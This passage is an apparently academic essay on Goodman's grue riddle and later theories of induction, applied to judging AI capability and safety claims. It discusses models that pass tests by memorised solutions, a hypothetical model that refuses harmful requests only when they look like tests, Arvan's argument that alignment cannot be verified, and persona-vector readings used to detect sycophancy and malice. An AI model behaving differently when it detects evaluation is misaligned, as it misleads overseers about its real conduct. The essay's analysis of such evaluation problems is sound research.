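The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are both live, since every examined emerald fits both and some emeralds remain unexamined. They conflict if there are emeralds nobody will examine before t, because such an emerald can't be both green and grue. Both have the antecedent "emerald", so only their consequents need comparing, and "green" is far better entrenched than "grue". The green hypothesis therefore overrides the grue one, unless a still better entrenched hypothesis conflicts with the green one. If the grue hypothesis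 is overridden, it is unprojectible. The green hypothesis is projectible if its other competitors are also overridden.

Entrenchment is used only at the last step, to break ties, so it cannot save a hypothesis from a counterexample. Europeans had projected "all swans are white" for centuries, but one black swan in Australia was enough to refute it.

The terms "unprojectible" and "nonprojectible" are easy to confuse. Suppose that every raven anyone has seen is black, and that every animal anyone has seen on a certain Arctic island is white. A raven lives on the island, but nobody has seen it. "All ravens are black" and "all animals on the island are white" conflict over that bird. If the two hypotheses are about equally well entrenched, neither overrides the other, and both are nonprojectible until someone finds the raven and checks its color. The example also shows that hypotheses can conflict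 without anyone knowing it, since these two conflict only if there is a raven on the island.

The last clause in the definition of overriding prevents an overridden hypothesis from overriding others. If "all emeralds are green" overrides a competitor, that competitor should not override a third hypothesis that doesn't conflict with "all emeralds are green."

### A perfect score in algebra

Goodman never applied his rule to a machine's test results, but doing so is easy. Suppose that a tester gives a model 200 algebra problems and the model solves them all. Suppose also that every problem had appeared in print or online before the date of the latest text in the model's training data. The score has to be perfect because the rule covers only claims about all cases of a kind. The physics agent tested by Chandra and colleagues failed once, which is enough to violate "the agent solves all such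 problems".

The tester concludes that the model solves all problems of this kind. A colleague suggests that it solves the ones published before its training data ended. The colleague's hypothesis follows from the tester's, because a model that solves all such problems also solves the older ones. The two hypotheses therefore do not conflict under Goodman's definition, and both may be projectible as long as some older problems remain untried.

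But she probably means the stronger claim that the model solves the older problems and will fail on newer ones. We can put this in the form "all A are B" by calling a run of the model date-bound if the model solves a problem older than the end of the training data or fails on a newer one. All 200 runs were both successful and date-bound. "Date-bound" is built like "grue", with success in place of green and failure in place of blue. The hypotheses "all runs on such problems succeed" and "all runs on such problems are date-bound" conflict over any run on a newer problem.

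Evaluators rightly take the colleague's hypothesis seriously, because the training data may have contained the older problems and their solutions. In that case the model could be like Kevin, the man in Harding and Sharadin's example who sorts Ming vases perfectly because he has memorized the labels. Yet a quick reading of Goodman's rule would let the tester dismiss the hypothesis, since people have projected success at a kind of problem for as long as there have been schools, while "date-bound" has no such history.

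Goodman has a fair defense against the charge that his rule wrongly rejects the hypothesis, because predicates can inherit entrenchment. "Date-bound" is new, but it belongs to an old family of hypotheses on which success stops where earlier exposure stops. A teacher who learns that last year's exam has been going around the class expects good marks on the old questions and worse marks on new ones. Evaluators have since found the same pattern in some models. If this record is strong enough to make the predicates of the two hypotheses about equally entrenched, neither hypothesis overrides the other and both are nonprojectible.

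That seems right, since a tester who has used only old problems should not claim that the model will solve new ones or that it will fail them. The rule still eliminates silly competitors. Suppose nobody ran the test on a Sunday. The results then fit "succeeds on weekdays and Saturdays and fails on Sundays", but the tester can ignore this predicate because hardly anyone has projected one like it about algebra.

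The defense has two weaknesses. First, Goodman gave no scale for measuring entrenchment, and he admitted that even the line between projecting a predicate and merely using it is inexact. A tester who wants to report good news can therefore insist that success at algebra is still much better entrenched. Second, a tester who applied the rule before anyone had found the pattern in models would have had only the analogy with pupils to go on. She might well have dismissed the date-bound hypothesis, even though the model she was testing could have been relying on memorized solutions.

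In practice, the tester is in a much better position than someone wondering whether emeralds are grue. Before t, no one can check the emeralds that would settle the question, because those are the ones not examined before t. But anyone can write a new algebra problem now and give it to the model. If the model solves it, the result contradicts the date-bound hypothesis, and if the model fails, the result contradicts the tester's own. Chandra and colleagues took this precaution by collecting unpublished problems, which removes this rival but leaves many others.

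### Antecedents, consequents and examinations

In a note, Goodman allowed that a predicate may be well entrenched as an antecedent and poorly entrenched as a consequent, or the other way around. "Third son" is a possible example. People have sometimes used it as an antecedent, for instance when they expected third sons to enter the church, but they rarely examine a few members of a group and conclude that the rest are third sons. Counting all uses together would therefore overstate how well entrenched the predicate is as a consequent.

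The distinction between antecedent and consequent is useful for terms based on examinations. Schools and employers have long projected hypotheses such as "everyone who passes the algebra examination can handle the algebra in a first physics course", where "passes the algebra examination" is the antecedent. The same predicate is the consequent when a teacher predicts from homework which pupils will pass. It has a long record of projection in both roles when applied to people.

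For AI models both are short, though the familiar wording hides this. Entrenchment belongs to classes, and the class of people who have passed the examination contains no models. Someone who now says that "anything that passes the examination can handle the physics course" is projecting from a wider class of people and models, which has been in use for only a few years. The old record doesn't settle whether to include the models, because it consists entirely of people and so fits "people who pass can handle the course and models that pass cannot" as well as it fits the claim about anything that passes.

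"Anything that passes" may inherit some entrenchment from a more general predicate, such as "tested thing", since engineers rely on tests of bridges and engines. But the inheritance is weak, because those tests weren't designed for people. A predicate's entrenchment as an antecedent and its entrenchment as a consequent can also grow at different rates. If developers regularly predict which of their models will pass an examination, the predicate will become entrenched for models as a consequent, but that would not support inferences that start from a pass.

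### Luck and habit

Goodman expected many readers to think he was trusting to luck. If past use decides which predicates are fit to project, it seems a remarkable coincidence that our ancestors settled on "green" and not on one of its innumerable rivals. He replied that this objection reverses the order of events. The habit of projecting certain predicates came before any recognition that they were fit to project, and in his words the well entrenched predicates "have thereby become the right ones".

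A critic might instead mean that it is lucky that the entrenched predicates lead to true predictions. Goodman answered that nobody knows that they will, since the untested emeralds may turn out to be grue. A test of whether a projection is legitimate today cannot depend on facts that nobody has yet determined.

Goodman's account is consistent, but it gives little reassurance to anyone who must act on the projection. A builder who wants to know whether the rod will bend learns only that people have usually sorted rods in this way. Goodman would say that no other theory of induction offers the builder a guarantee either, and he seems to be right. His critics may still hope for a reason that is stronger than habit, even if it is not a guarantee. Several have looked for one in natural kinds or in causes.

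Others have suggested a psychological explanation, that human minds are built to notice green and not grue. Goodman thought such a discovery would not conflict with his rule. It would only explain people's initial choices, which he was content to attribute to chance. *Goodman and the Project of a Constructional Definition of “Valid Induction”* similarly concludes that findings about the mechanism behind projection may help to adjust the rule but cannot replace entrenchment.

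The rule favors whatever people have projected before, so it seems to leave scientists no room to introduce new ideas. Goodman had several answers. A new word may pick out an old class and share its record, or it may inherit entrenchment from a more general predicate. Most importantly, a hypothesis in new terms needs no record unless it conflicts with a better entrenched one, and many new hypotheses concern matters on which nobody had a view. Once a counterexample refutes an old hypothesis, the new one no longer has to compete with it.

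These answers deal with most of the worry about conservatism, but they leave a problem that matters especially for capability claims. Entrenchment depends on how often people have projected a predicate, whether or not those projections succeeded. This does little harm where people check their projections, because counterexamples remove the bad hypotheses. But if thousands of readers see high scores, conclude that various models have strong reasoning ability, and never check, each conclusion still counts as a projection. "Has strong reasoning ability" then becomes better entrenched as a term for models without any new evidence.

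### Knowing the record

Dorst takes Goodman's rule more seriously than most critics do, and raises a deeper difficulty. To find out how well entrenched "green" is, we have to know which class people picked out when they used the word. Everything people have correctly called green so far was also grue, so it is unclear how we know that earlier speakers were talking about green things rather than grue ones.

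He compares this with a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she had always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both operations, and if she had meant quus, she should have answered 5. If she appeals to a rule she had in mind, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together, the skeptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

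Dorst argues that Goodman has no way to stop this. Pointing at green things doesn't help, since they are grue too. A description doesn't help either, because a skeptic can also reinterpret its words. Nor can Goodman appeal to a shared human sense of similarity, because he denied that projectible predicates share any feature that such a sense could detect. So on Dorst's account, facts about what people have projected are no more accessible than facts about which classes matter in nature.

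Goodman could reply that every explanation has to take something as clear, and that it is reasonable to start from the fact that people who share a language mean the same things by their words. Dorst considers this reply and thinks it draws an arbitrary line, since the same doubts apply on both sides. He has a point, but its practical force is limited because a tester doesn't seriously doubt what her colleagues mean by "solved". The argument does show that the record already depends on induction, so one couldn't use it to justify induction to somebody who accepted none.

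Dorst also applies Goodman's trick to the rule itself. A rival rule might be that well entrenched hypotheses are projectible before t and unprojectible afterwards. All past practice fits both rules equally well, and preferring Goodman's because its terms are better entrenched would be circular. Dorst does not consider this problem crippling, and any general rule of induction seems to face a similar one.

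### The dispute of the 1970s

The technical debate was about whether the rule classifies hypotheses as Goodman wanted. It might fail to because one evenly matched competitor is enough to make a hypothesis nonprojectible, as in the draw between the ravens and the island animals. If every hypothesis had such a competitor, none would be projectible, and the rule would exclude "all emeralds are green" along with "all emeralds are grue".

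Andrzej Zabludowski argued in 1974 that, with some ingenuity, one can construct for practically any reasonable hypothesis a conflicting one that is also live and whose predicates are entrenched enough that nothing overrides it. *An improvement on Zabludowski's critique of Goodman's theory of projection* (1975) followed in the same journal a year later. Goodman and his colleague Joseph Ullian answered in a series of replies, and Zabludowski continued his attack until 1982. Dorst calls the attacks ingenious and the rebuttals equally brilliant.

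Creath (1978), in *A Query on Entrenchment*, granted that Goodman and his associates had defended the theory ingeniously, but thought an obstacle to applying it remained. Philosophers never agreed that the rule works in every case, and most turned to other solutions. The basic idea is less damaged than this suggests, because Zabludowski's competitors are artificial, and a tester may be right to ignore them even if she can't say exactly why. But Goodman had set out to say exactly why, and if his rule needs a further judgment about which competitors to take seriously, then the record alone does not settle what is projectible.

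### Doing without the record

More recently, the philosopher Wolfgang Freitag has proposed a solution based on how people come to know that the examined cases satisfy a predicate, rather than on entrenchment. A jeweler can see that an emerald is green without knowing the date. To know that it is grue, she has to know both that it is green and that someone has examined it before t. But she can't project "examined before t" onto the remaining emeralds, because they are by definition the ones that nobody examines before t. Freitag concludes that her evidence for "grue" depends on a condition that none of the remaining emeralds meet, and that this defeats the projection, a problem he calls derivative defeat.

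The proposal explains why projecting "grue" feels like cheating, which a count of past uses does not. Dorst, replying in *Bet Accepted* (2018), denies that the proposal solves the riddle. An obvious objection is that someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" might say that he sees at once that the stone is grue and needs the date to work out that it is green. Freitag's supporters can answer that the evidence a person relies on matters, not the words he was taught. If the speaker mistook the date, he would be wrong about "grue" but still right about how the stone looks.

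Freitag's idea gives a different result from Goodman's in the algebra test. The tester knows that the 200 runs were date-bound only because she knows that the model succeeded and that the problems were old. She can't extend "old" to the new problems, so the 200 results don't support the prediction that the model will fail them. That seems correct. But her colleague based the prediction on how developers train models and on the chance that the training text contained the answers, not on those results. This gives the tester a reason to doubt that the model's success will carry over to new problems, even if nobody has ever projected "date-bound".

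## Other grounds for the choice: kinds, causes and local facts

The colleague expected the model to fail on new algebra problems because of how developers train models. She would have had the same reason if nobody had ever projected a predicate like "date-bound". Many philosophers conclude, against Goodman, that something about emeralds, rods or models makes a predicate fit to project, and that the history of people's projections is at most a sign of it. They disagree about what that something is.

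### Kinds of things

W. V. Quine, who wrote the 1947 paper with Goodman, suggested in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that a projectible predicate is one that is true of all and only the things of a kind, and that things of a kind are similar to one another. He couldn't define similarity in more basic terms, and he thought that people are born with a sense of it. A child who has heard people call a few things yellow soon uses the word much as everyone else does. Natural selection would explain why this sense is often a good guide, because animals that grouped berries or snakes badly tended to leave fewer descendants.

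Quine applied the idea to disposition words. To call an untested lump soluble is, roughly, to say that it is of a kind with lumps that have dissolved. Quine agreed with Goodman that "of a kind" was unsatisfactory as it stood, but he expected the sciences to replace it. Once chemists know which molecular structure makes things dissolve, they can define "soluble" by that structure and stop talking about likeness. Quine considered this a mark of a mature science. Theory also corrects the inborn sense of similarity. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists group it with the kangaroo.

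The weakness of this account is that natural selection tuned our sense of similarity to a narrow range of problems. Color, for example, matters a great deal when gathering fruit but hardly at all in basic physics. Evolution would not have given people a sense of which tasks are alike for a language model. Two algebra problems that a teacher sees as the same exercise may draw on quite different parts of a model's training. An evaluator who followed Quine would therefore look for a theory to replace her own sense of what is alike, but for most capability claims nobody has one.

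Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, explained why some kinds support induction. He began with a difficulty he found in John Locke. Suppose that every tested sample of a substance has had a certain power because of its microstructure. This gives us a reason to expect the same power in other samples only if we have reason to think their microstructure is similar. We have no such reason if people drew the boundaries of the substance however they liked. Categories used for induction therefore have to fit the causes at work in the world.

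For Boyd, many natural kinds are clusters of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together. The members of an animal species, for example, share their anatomy and behavior imperfectly, and there may be no single property that all of them have and nothing else has. Interbreeding helps to hold the cluster together. By contrast, people can define "fish fork" more or less as they please, because nobody's inductions depend on it. *Induction and Natural Kinds* reports that Hilary Kornblith used the same account to explain why induction is reliable. In his view, the properties in a cluster reinforce each other, so someone who finds a few of them can expect the rest.

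This gives an evaluator something definite to check. Pupils who pass an algebra examination can usually solve new algebra problems too, partly because their memories are limited. Hardly anyone could pass by memorizing thousands of worked solutions, so those who pass have mostly learned the method. A language model may have no such limit. If the limit helped hold the cluster together, the same examination could stop being a good sign of the skill when a model takes it.

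In *Natural Kindness*, Slater (2015) objects that Boyd's emphasis on mechanisms makes the account too restrictive, although he grants that it often makes sense for scientists to look for mechanisms. The objection has some force here, because an evaluator might find that two skills go together in many models without knowing why, and it would be odd to forbid her to use that fact.

A deeper problem is that supposing the mechanism also operates in the untested members of the kind is already a projection, since nobody has looked for it there. Boyd accepts this. He holds that judgments about what is projectible are almost always judgments about how plausible a theory is in the light of other theories, and that scientists may have to revise these judgments. He concludes that no principle of induction is justified independently of experience. His account therefore improves people's inductions by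 drawing on earlier ones, but it does not explain how the earliest inductions began.

Goodman thought that projection might explain which kinds are genuine, rather than the other way round. Mueller (1995), in *Natural Kinds and Projectible Predicates*, quotes his suggestion that the entrenchment of classes "is some measure for their genuineness as kinds". On this view, the long record of projecting "emerald" justifies calling emeralds a genuine kind. According to Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, Goodman claimed only that some kinds are relevant to this or that purpose, while philosophers tend to reserve the word "natural" for the fundamental kinds that Quine called cosmic.

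The marsupial mouse counts against Goodman's suggestion. When European zoologists first dissected one, "mouse" had a far longer record than "marsupial", yet they had good reason to expect the next specimen to reproduce as kangaroos do. Goodman can say that the dissection refuted some hypotheses about mice and that "marsupial" inherited entrenchment from "mammal". But Boyd's explanation is more direct, since the animal shares ancestry with the kangaroo and that ancestry produces their shared anatomy. His view is also less vulnerable to mere repetition, since thousands of unchecked conclusions about models' "strong reasoning ability" would not create a mechanism that makes the various abilities occur together.

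Freitag, in *The Disjunctive Riddle and the Grue-Paradox*, argues that anyone who appeals to entrenchment or naturalness must explain why a lack of it should make an induction bad. He thinks nobody has done so satisfactorily. His own example uses only ordinary predicates. Someone draws 99 of the 100 balls in an urn, finds that they are plastic, and knows that the last one is wooden. All 99 are also "plastic or blue". If she could project this predicate to the last ball, she would conclude that it is blue, because it isn't plastic. The projection fails because her only evidence for "plastic or blue" was that the balls were plastic, and she knows that the last one isn't.

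### Would the emeralds have been green anyway?

Frank Jackson had already denied, in *Grue* (1975), that some predicates are fit for projection and others are not. He thought that people could project any predicate in the right circumstances, and that the trouble with "grue" lies in how the examined emeralds came to be grue.

Someone who has seen lobsters only on dinner plates may have seen only red ones. If she knows that cooking made them red, she shouldn't conclude that the lobsters in the sea are red. Jackson generalized from such cases. Suppose that the examined F's are all G and all have a feature H that the remaining F's lack. If we know that the examined F's would not have been G without H, then their being G does not support the claim that the remaining F's are G.

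H is being cooked in the lobster case and being examined in the emerald case. A green emerald that a jeweler examined last year would still have been green if nobody had ever examined it. But it would then have been bleen, not grue, because it would have been green and unexamined. So its being grue depended on the examination, while its being green did not. Jackson's condition therefore blocks projecting "grue" and permits projecting "green", without any reference to what people have projected before.

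Peter Godfrey-Smith brought this idea closer to statistics in *Goodman's Problem and Scientific Methodology* (2003). In *Online Papers*, he summarizes his thesis: much of the grue problem is a case of two familiar troubles in data analysis, confounding and bias. *Confounding Grue*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates bias with a survey in which everyone who completed it said that they would answer a survey. We learn nothing from this about the people who threw the form away. Statisticians respond by looking for a way to reach those people, not by banning the predicate "would answer a survey".

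Jackson's original condition fails for some invented predicates. Examined emeroses (emeralds examined before t, or roses examined later) would have been green even if nobody had examined them, so the condition allows the conclusion that all emeroses are green. But if nobody had examined them, they would not have been emeroses. Jackson and Robert Pargetter revised the condition in 1980 to exclude such cases. Godfrey-Smith then found a variant that the revised condition does not exclude, which applies to all emeralds, examined or not, and to unexamined roses.

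Jackson and Godfrey-Smith also differ over whether the investigator's knowledge matters. Jackson's condition concerns what the investigator knows, so it allows a diner who has never heard that cooking changes the color of lobsters to conclude that all lobsters are red. For Godfrey-Smith, the dependence itself spoils the inference, whether or not anyone knows of it. This rules out the diner's inference but seems too strict in other cases. Most crows are black because of a pigment that albino crows lack. If someone has seen a thousand black crows and concludes that all crows are black, her conclusion is false, but she has not reasoned badly. It helps to ask separately whether she reasoned well from what she knew and whether her sample was in fact fair, and an evaluator needs a good answer to both.

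#### A model whose answers depend on signs of a test

Suppose a tester gives a model 300 requests for help in forging prescriptions, and the model refuses them all. The requests look like test items because they use placeholder names, contain no typing errors and follow no earlier conversation. Training could leave a model disposed to refuse when these signs are present and to help when they are absent. The refusals would then depend on the signs, as the lobsters' color depended on the cooking.

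The tester can rewrite the 300 requests in the style of ordinary users, still asking for the same help, and run them again. If the model refuses 295 of the new versions, the signs made little difference. If it refuses only 120, the original result is very weak evidence about ordinary use.

The rewritten requests are still part of a test, because the tester has to record an output to score it, but they no longer look like one. For emeralds, the only question is whether examining the stone affects its color. Chemists have good reason to say that it doesn't, since the color comes from traces of metals that were in the stone long before anyone dug it up. Recording a model's output presumably doesn't change the output either, but signs of a test in the text could. The tester can vary those signs, though she can remove only the ones she has thought of.

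#### The return of the counterfactual

"It would still have been green" is a counterfactual, and Goodman refused to take counterfactuals as understood. He had hoped first to find out which generalizations are fit to project, and then to use them to say what would have happened if things had been otherwise. Combining Jackson's account of projection with Goodman's account of counterfactuals would therefore be circular, because Jackson relies on counterfactuals to explain projection.

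Warren (2021) defends the approach against two versions of this worry in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*. In the first, which Adina Roskies raised, a believer in grue might insist that the jeweler's emerald would have been grue, and therefore blue, if nobody had examined it. Jackson needs to know that this is false, but any argument against it may seem to assume what he set out to prove. Warren replies that the believer in grue disagrees with everyone else about the physical world, since he thinks a stone's color depends on whether somebody looks at it. Our reasons for rejecting that come from a whole theory of nature, which people built up by observing and by looking for good explanations. It is fair to use that theory to judge a newly invented predicate.

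Dorst's version is harder to make precise. On the usual account, the counterfactual "if A were true, B would be true" is true if B holds in the possible A-situations most similar to the actual one. A speaker brought up on "grue" might agree with us about every actual fact and still judge a situation in which the unexamined stone is blue to be the more similar one. Warren answers that such a speaker would mean something different by "similar" or "would" than we do, and so would not be contradicting us.

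Warren's first reply seems right, and his second is at least plausible. But both leave Jackson relying on inductions that people have already made, and Goodman would have asked what made those legitimate. Jackson's condition is best understood as a check that people can apply to a projection once they know a good deal about the world.

The tester can run this check without a counterfactual. She doesn't need to know what the model would have done with the 17th request if it had lacked the signs, because she can compare 300 actual runs with the signs to 300 actual runs without them. Her claim about requests from ordinary users is then a projection from the runs that most resemble them. Goodman could have accepted each of these steps, though he would have wanted a fuller account of what counts as resemblance.

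### Norton's local facts

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton thinks that what makes an inductive inference good is always some fact about its particular subject, not a general rule. Logicians have often written inductive inferences in the form "some A's are B, therefore all A's are B", and then tried to say which A's and B's are suitable. Norton thinks every such attempt fails because the answer depends on facts about the subject.

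His main example is Marie Curie's work on radium. She had only tiny specks of radium chloride, and from them she inferred the crystal form of all radium chloride. She did not infer that all samples of it are tiny, although every sample she had seen was. She was entitled to the first inference because crystallographers had established in the nineteenth century that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. There is no similar fact about how large a sample can be.

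Size can still support induction in some domains. Biologists can generalize about the size of living things, because an insect as big as a person could not support its own weight or get enough oxygen. "Size" is therefore a good predicate to project for beetles but not for samples of salt. Goodman's rule can account for some of this difference because it compares whole hypotheses, but only by appeal to what people have projected about beetles and salts, whereas Norton can explain why those projections were sensible.

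Norton supports the theory with a more general argument. The conclusion of an inductive inference goes beyond its premises, so there are always possible worlds in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. He calls these worlds hostile to the inference. For example, a long run of snowy winters is a good reason to expect another if the climate is stable, but it may not be if the climate is warming. Anyone who makes the inference assumes that the actual world is not hostile in this respect, and if that assumption is true, it is the fact that licenses the inference.

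An evaluator who accepted this would have to name the fact that supports her inference. If she drew 200 items at random from a pool of 10,000, the random draw supports an estimate of how the model would do on the rest of the pool, but not a claim about problems outside it. To go from short sums to forty-digit ones, she might rely on the model adding digit by digit and carrying in the same way at any length, if it does. If she can't name anything that would connect the tested problems with the others, then on Norton's theory she has no license for the claim, even if the score was perfect, though the claim may still be true.

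Critics object that this only replaces one induction that needs justifying with another. Crystallographers learned their fact about crystal forms by induction from the crystals they had examined. According to Norton's theory, their inference needed a further fact to license it, and that fact also rested on induction. The chain of justifications either goes on forever, returns to its starting point, or ends in facts that nothing supports.

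Norton answers at length in a later book, *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*. He argues that the facts of a mature science support one another in many directions rather than in a chain, like the stones of an arch, none of which holds up all the rest. Scientists rely on provisional hypotheses until they have enough evidence to do without them, just as builders use scaffolding while they put up an arch.

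This answer explains well how a particular inference in chemistry can be legitimate, but it works less well against the grue problem. The crystals that people examined before t had a characteristic form, but they also had a "characteristic form if examined before t and some other form if not". Somebody could construct a whole alternative chemistry from such facts, and they would support one another too. Norton could reply that no one has ever built a science like that, but this reply resembles Goodman's own, because it appeals to what people have actually done.

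The arch also shows why claims about the capabilities of AI models are harder to support than claims about crystals. Crystallographers had a century of connected results to draw on, while AI researchers have far fewer settled facts about which abilities go together, and the models keep changing.

### The claim that nothing licenses the choice

Some people draw a much more radical conclusion, that no way of going from tested to untested cases is better than any other. They often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. In its simplest form, it concerns a finite set of cases, each with one of k possible labels. A learning method uses the labels of the tested cases to predict the labels of the others. If we count errors only on the untested cases and average over every possible labeling of the whole set, giving each labeling equal weight, every method has the same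 average error rate, 1 − 1/k.

A model that attempts four algebra problems, A, B, C and D, will either solve or fail each one, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible results. If a tester gives the model A and B and it solves both, four possibilities remain for C and D. The table shows how many correct predictions each of three methods would make in those four cases.

| What happens on C and D | Predict that it solves both | Predict that it fails both | Predict that it solves C and fails D |
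|---|---|---|---|
| solves both | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| solves C, fails D | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| fails C, solves D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| fails both | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

Each method gets one of the two predictions right on average, an error rate of 1/2, whatever the model did on A and B. A method that always predicts the opposite of what has happened so far does as well as any other.

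The theorem is correct, but its conclusion depends entirely on the equal weights. Giving the 16 results equal weight amounts to assuming that a fair coin toss decides whether the model solves each of the four problems. Earlier tosses are no guide to later ones. The theorem therefore applies to a world in which tests carry no information, so nobody there can benefit from them. Carnap rejected this weighting in 1950 for that reason.

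The answer changes if we weight the results differently. Suppose we give equal weight to each possible number of solved problems, from none to four, and divide that weight evenly among the results with that number. Once the model has solved A and B, it has a 12/20 chance of solving both C and D, a 3/20 chance of solving only C, a 3/20 chance of solving only D, and a 2/20 chance of solving neither. Someone who predicts two successes will get an average of 1.5 of the 2 predictions right, while someone who predicts two failures will get 0.5 right.

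But these weights can't settle the matter either. We can call a problem "grolved" if it is A or B and the model solves it, or if it is C or D and the model fails it. If we count grolved problems instead of solved ones and weight the totals the same way, the two methods swap places, and the prediction of two failures is right 1.5 times out of 2. This confirms Goodman's argument that a tester has to add something that the results do not contain, though some additions may still be better than others.

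#### Arvan's argument about alignment

In *"Interpretability" and "Alignment" Are Fool's Errands* (2024), the philosopher Marcus Arvan applies Goodman's riddle to AI safety. He argues that developers could never verify that they had aligned a model, that is, made it behave in accordance with human values. However many tests a model passes, its record fits the hypothesis that it has learned to behave well, but also infinitely many hypotheses on which it behaves well until some new condition arises and badly afterwards. Arvan concludes that no body of evidence can reliably show which of these a model has learned, and that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment.

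Arvan is right that finite tests can't prove how a model will behave in untested cases. But his conclusion about probability treats the number of bad hypotheses as a reason to think that one of them is true, which is the same equal weighting used in the no-free-lunch theorem. By that reasoning, copper will very probably stop conducting electricity tomorrow, because there are infinitely many moments at which it might stop and only one hypothesis on which it never does.

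Goodman distinguishes a valid inference from a guarantee, because a valid inference can still lead to a false prediction. An evaluator can therefore legitimately infer that a model will go on behaving well, though she can't be certain of it.

This reply leaves much of Arvan's worry unanswered. Some of the rival hypotheses about models are much better supported than the idea that copper will suddenly change. Evaluators have specific reasons to suspect that a model might behave differently when a request shows no signs of being a test, or when it has an opportunity that no tester could safely give it. Goodman's distinction gives no grounds for dismissing these suspicions. It also doesn't determine how much risk to accept. A valid inference may be enough for someone choosing a model to sort letters but far too little for someone about to give it control of a power grid.

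### Mechanisms inside a model as an auxiliary predicate

Quine expected chemists to replace talk of likeness with talk of structure, and researchers in interpretability, who study what goes on inside AI models, hope to do something similar. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The activations on a given run are actual events, and a researcher can read them before the model produces any output. They could therefore serve as an auxiliary predicate, like the pattern the metallurgist found in rods she had not pressed.

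Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues tried this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). To study sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, they gave a model a set of questions, sometimes telling it to be sycophantic and sometimes telling it not to be. They averaged the activations for each group of responses and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and researchers can measure how far new activations lie along it. They did the same for malice and for a tendency to invent facts.

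They then turned to questions they had not used to find the directions. They took the reading at the end of each prompt, before the model began its response, and compared it with a score for how strongly the response showed the trait. The correlations were between 0.75 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. This corresponds to the metallurgist seeing the pattern in rods 7, 8 and 9, then pressing them and finding that they mostly bend.

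Much of the correlation came from the contrast between different kinds of instruction, and it was considerably weaker among prompts of the same kind. The readings therefore worked well for distinguishing a model instructed to flatter from one instructed not to, which anyone could also do by reading the prompt. They were less reliable where an evaluator would most want them, in cases where nothing in the text reveals the behavior.

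Unlike the metallurgist with her pattern, Chen and colleagues also had causal evidence for projecting the reading. When they pushed the activations along the direction for a trait, the trait became stronger in the responses. Boyd would ask for this sort of evidence, because it indicates that what they measured helps to produce the behavior and does not merely accompany it. An accidental match such as "made on a Tuesday" would fail this kind of test.

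Infinitely many hypotheses still fit all of these readings and experiments, as Arvan would reply, but fewer of the plausible ones do, because they now have to fit the activations and the effects of changing them as well as the outputs. A more practical difficulty is that a model may have several ways of producing the same behavior, just as different structures can make different materials flexible. So although a high reading on a new prompt is fairly good evidence that the trait will appear, a low reading is weaker evidence that it won't. The model may flatter the user in a way that nobody has measured, especially if the prompt is very unlike the ones the researchers used.

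## Using results from other tasks and other models

Researchers can rarely predict a model's behavior from its activations alone, but they usually know how the model did on other tasks and how other models did on the same task. Goodman thought that such indirect evidence changes how much we can infer from a few direct observations, and he used another example about marbles to explain how.

### Overhypotheses

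Someone draws two marbles from a bag, and both are red. This is only a weak reason to think every marble in the bag is red. But suppose she has already emptied a dozen other bags from the same stack, and each held marbles of a single color, blue in some bags and white in others. The two red marbles are now a strong reason to think the whole bag is red, even though no earlier bag had a red marble in it. If each of the other bags had held a mixture of colors, the same two marbles would be a weaker reason than they were at the start.

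Goodman called "every bagful in the stack is uniform in color" a positive overhypothesis of "every marble in this bag is red". The original hypothesis is about single marbles, while the overhypothesis is about whole bagfuls, including this one. A well-supported positive overhypothesis makes the original hypothesis more projectible. A negative overhypothesis, such as "every bagful in the stack is mixed in color", makes it less projectible. A hypothesis's initial projectibility still depends on entrenchment, and overhypotheses then raise or lower it. Goodman could therefore say that one projectible hypothesis is more projectible than another, which his rule for choosing between rival predicates didn't allow.

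This reasoning is easy to misuse. Goodman invented the word "bagleet", which applies to naval fleets and to one particular bag of marbles. Suppose that every fleet anyone has examined is uniform in color. Then "every bagleet is uniform in color" has plenty of support and no counterexamples, and it is a positive overhypothesis about the bag. But the colors of fleets are not evidence about the colors of marbles. Goodman's explanation was that hardly anyone has ever projected "bagleet", so the overhypothesis has almost no projectibility of its own to pass on.

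On Goodman's account, the force of an overhypothesis depends on how projectible, well supported and specific it is. A dozen uniform bags of marbles give it more support than one. If most bags in the country are uniform but those in a particular stack are mixed, the stack is the better guide to another bag from it, because a hypothesis about the stack is more specific than one about the country.

In testing, a bag corresponds to a family of tasks, such as problems in elementary probability. A marble corresponds to one item, and its color to whether the model solved it. If the model has tended to solve either nearly everything or nearly nothing in a family, a tester can infer a lot from its first result in a new family. But she has to choose the families with care. If she groups a new kind of tax question with chess puzzles that the model always solves, the group is a bagleet, and the chess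 results don't support a prediction about the tax questions.

### Learning how uniform the bags are

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, turned Goodman's example into a calculation. They wanted to explain how children learn so much from so few examples. A two-year-old who learns the name of one new object, for instance, tends to extend it to other things of the same shape rather than the same color. The calculation has four lines, in which "~" means "is drawn at random from":

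α ~ Exponential(λ)
β ~ Dirichlet(1)
θᵢ ~ Dirichlet(αβ)
yᵢ ~ Multinomial(nᵢ, θᵢ)

The lines are easiest to read from the bottom up. The counts of each color among nᵢ marbles drawn from bag i are yᵢ. They depend on θᵢ, the true proportions of the colors in that bag. Those proportions depend on β, the average mix of colors across the stack, and on α, which controls how far individual bags depart from that average. When α is small, almost every bag is close to a single color, and when it is large, every bag looks like the stack as a whole. A pair of values for α and β is an overhypothesis, and the top two lines give the learner's expectations about α and β before she has seen any marbles.

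With only two colors, the third line is a Beta distribution. Suppose α is known and b is the average share of successes across families. After s successes on n items from a new family, the chance of success on the next item is (αb + s)/(α + n). In effect, the tester adds α imaginary earlier items to the n real ones.

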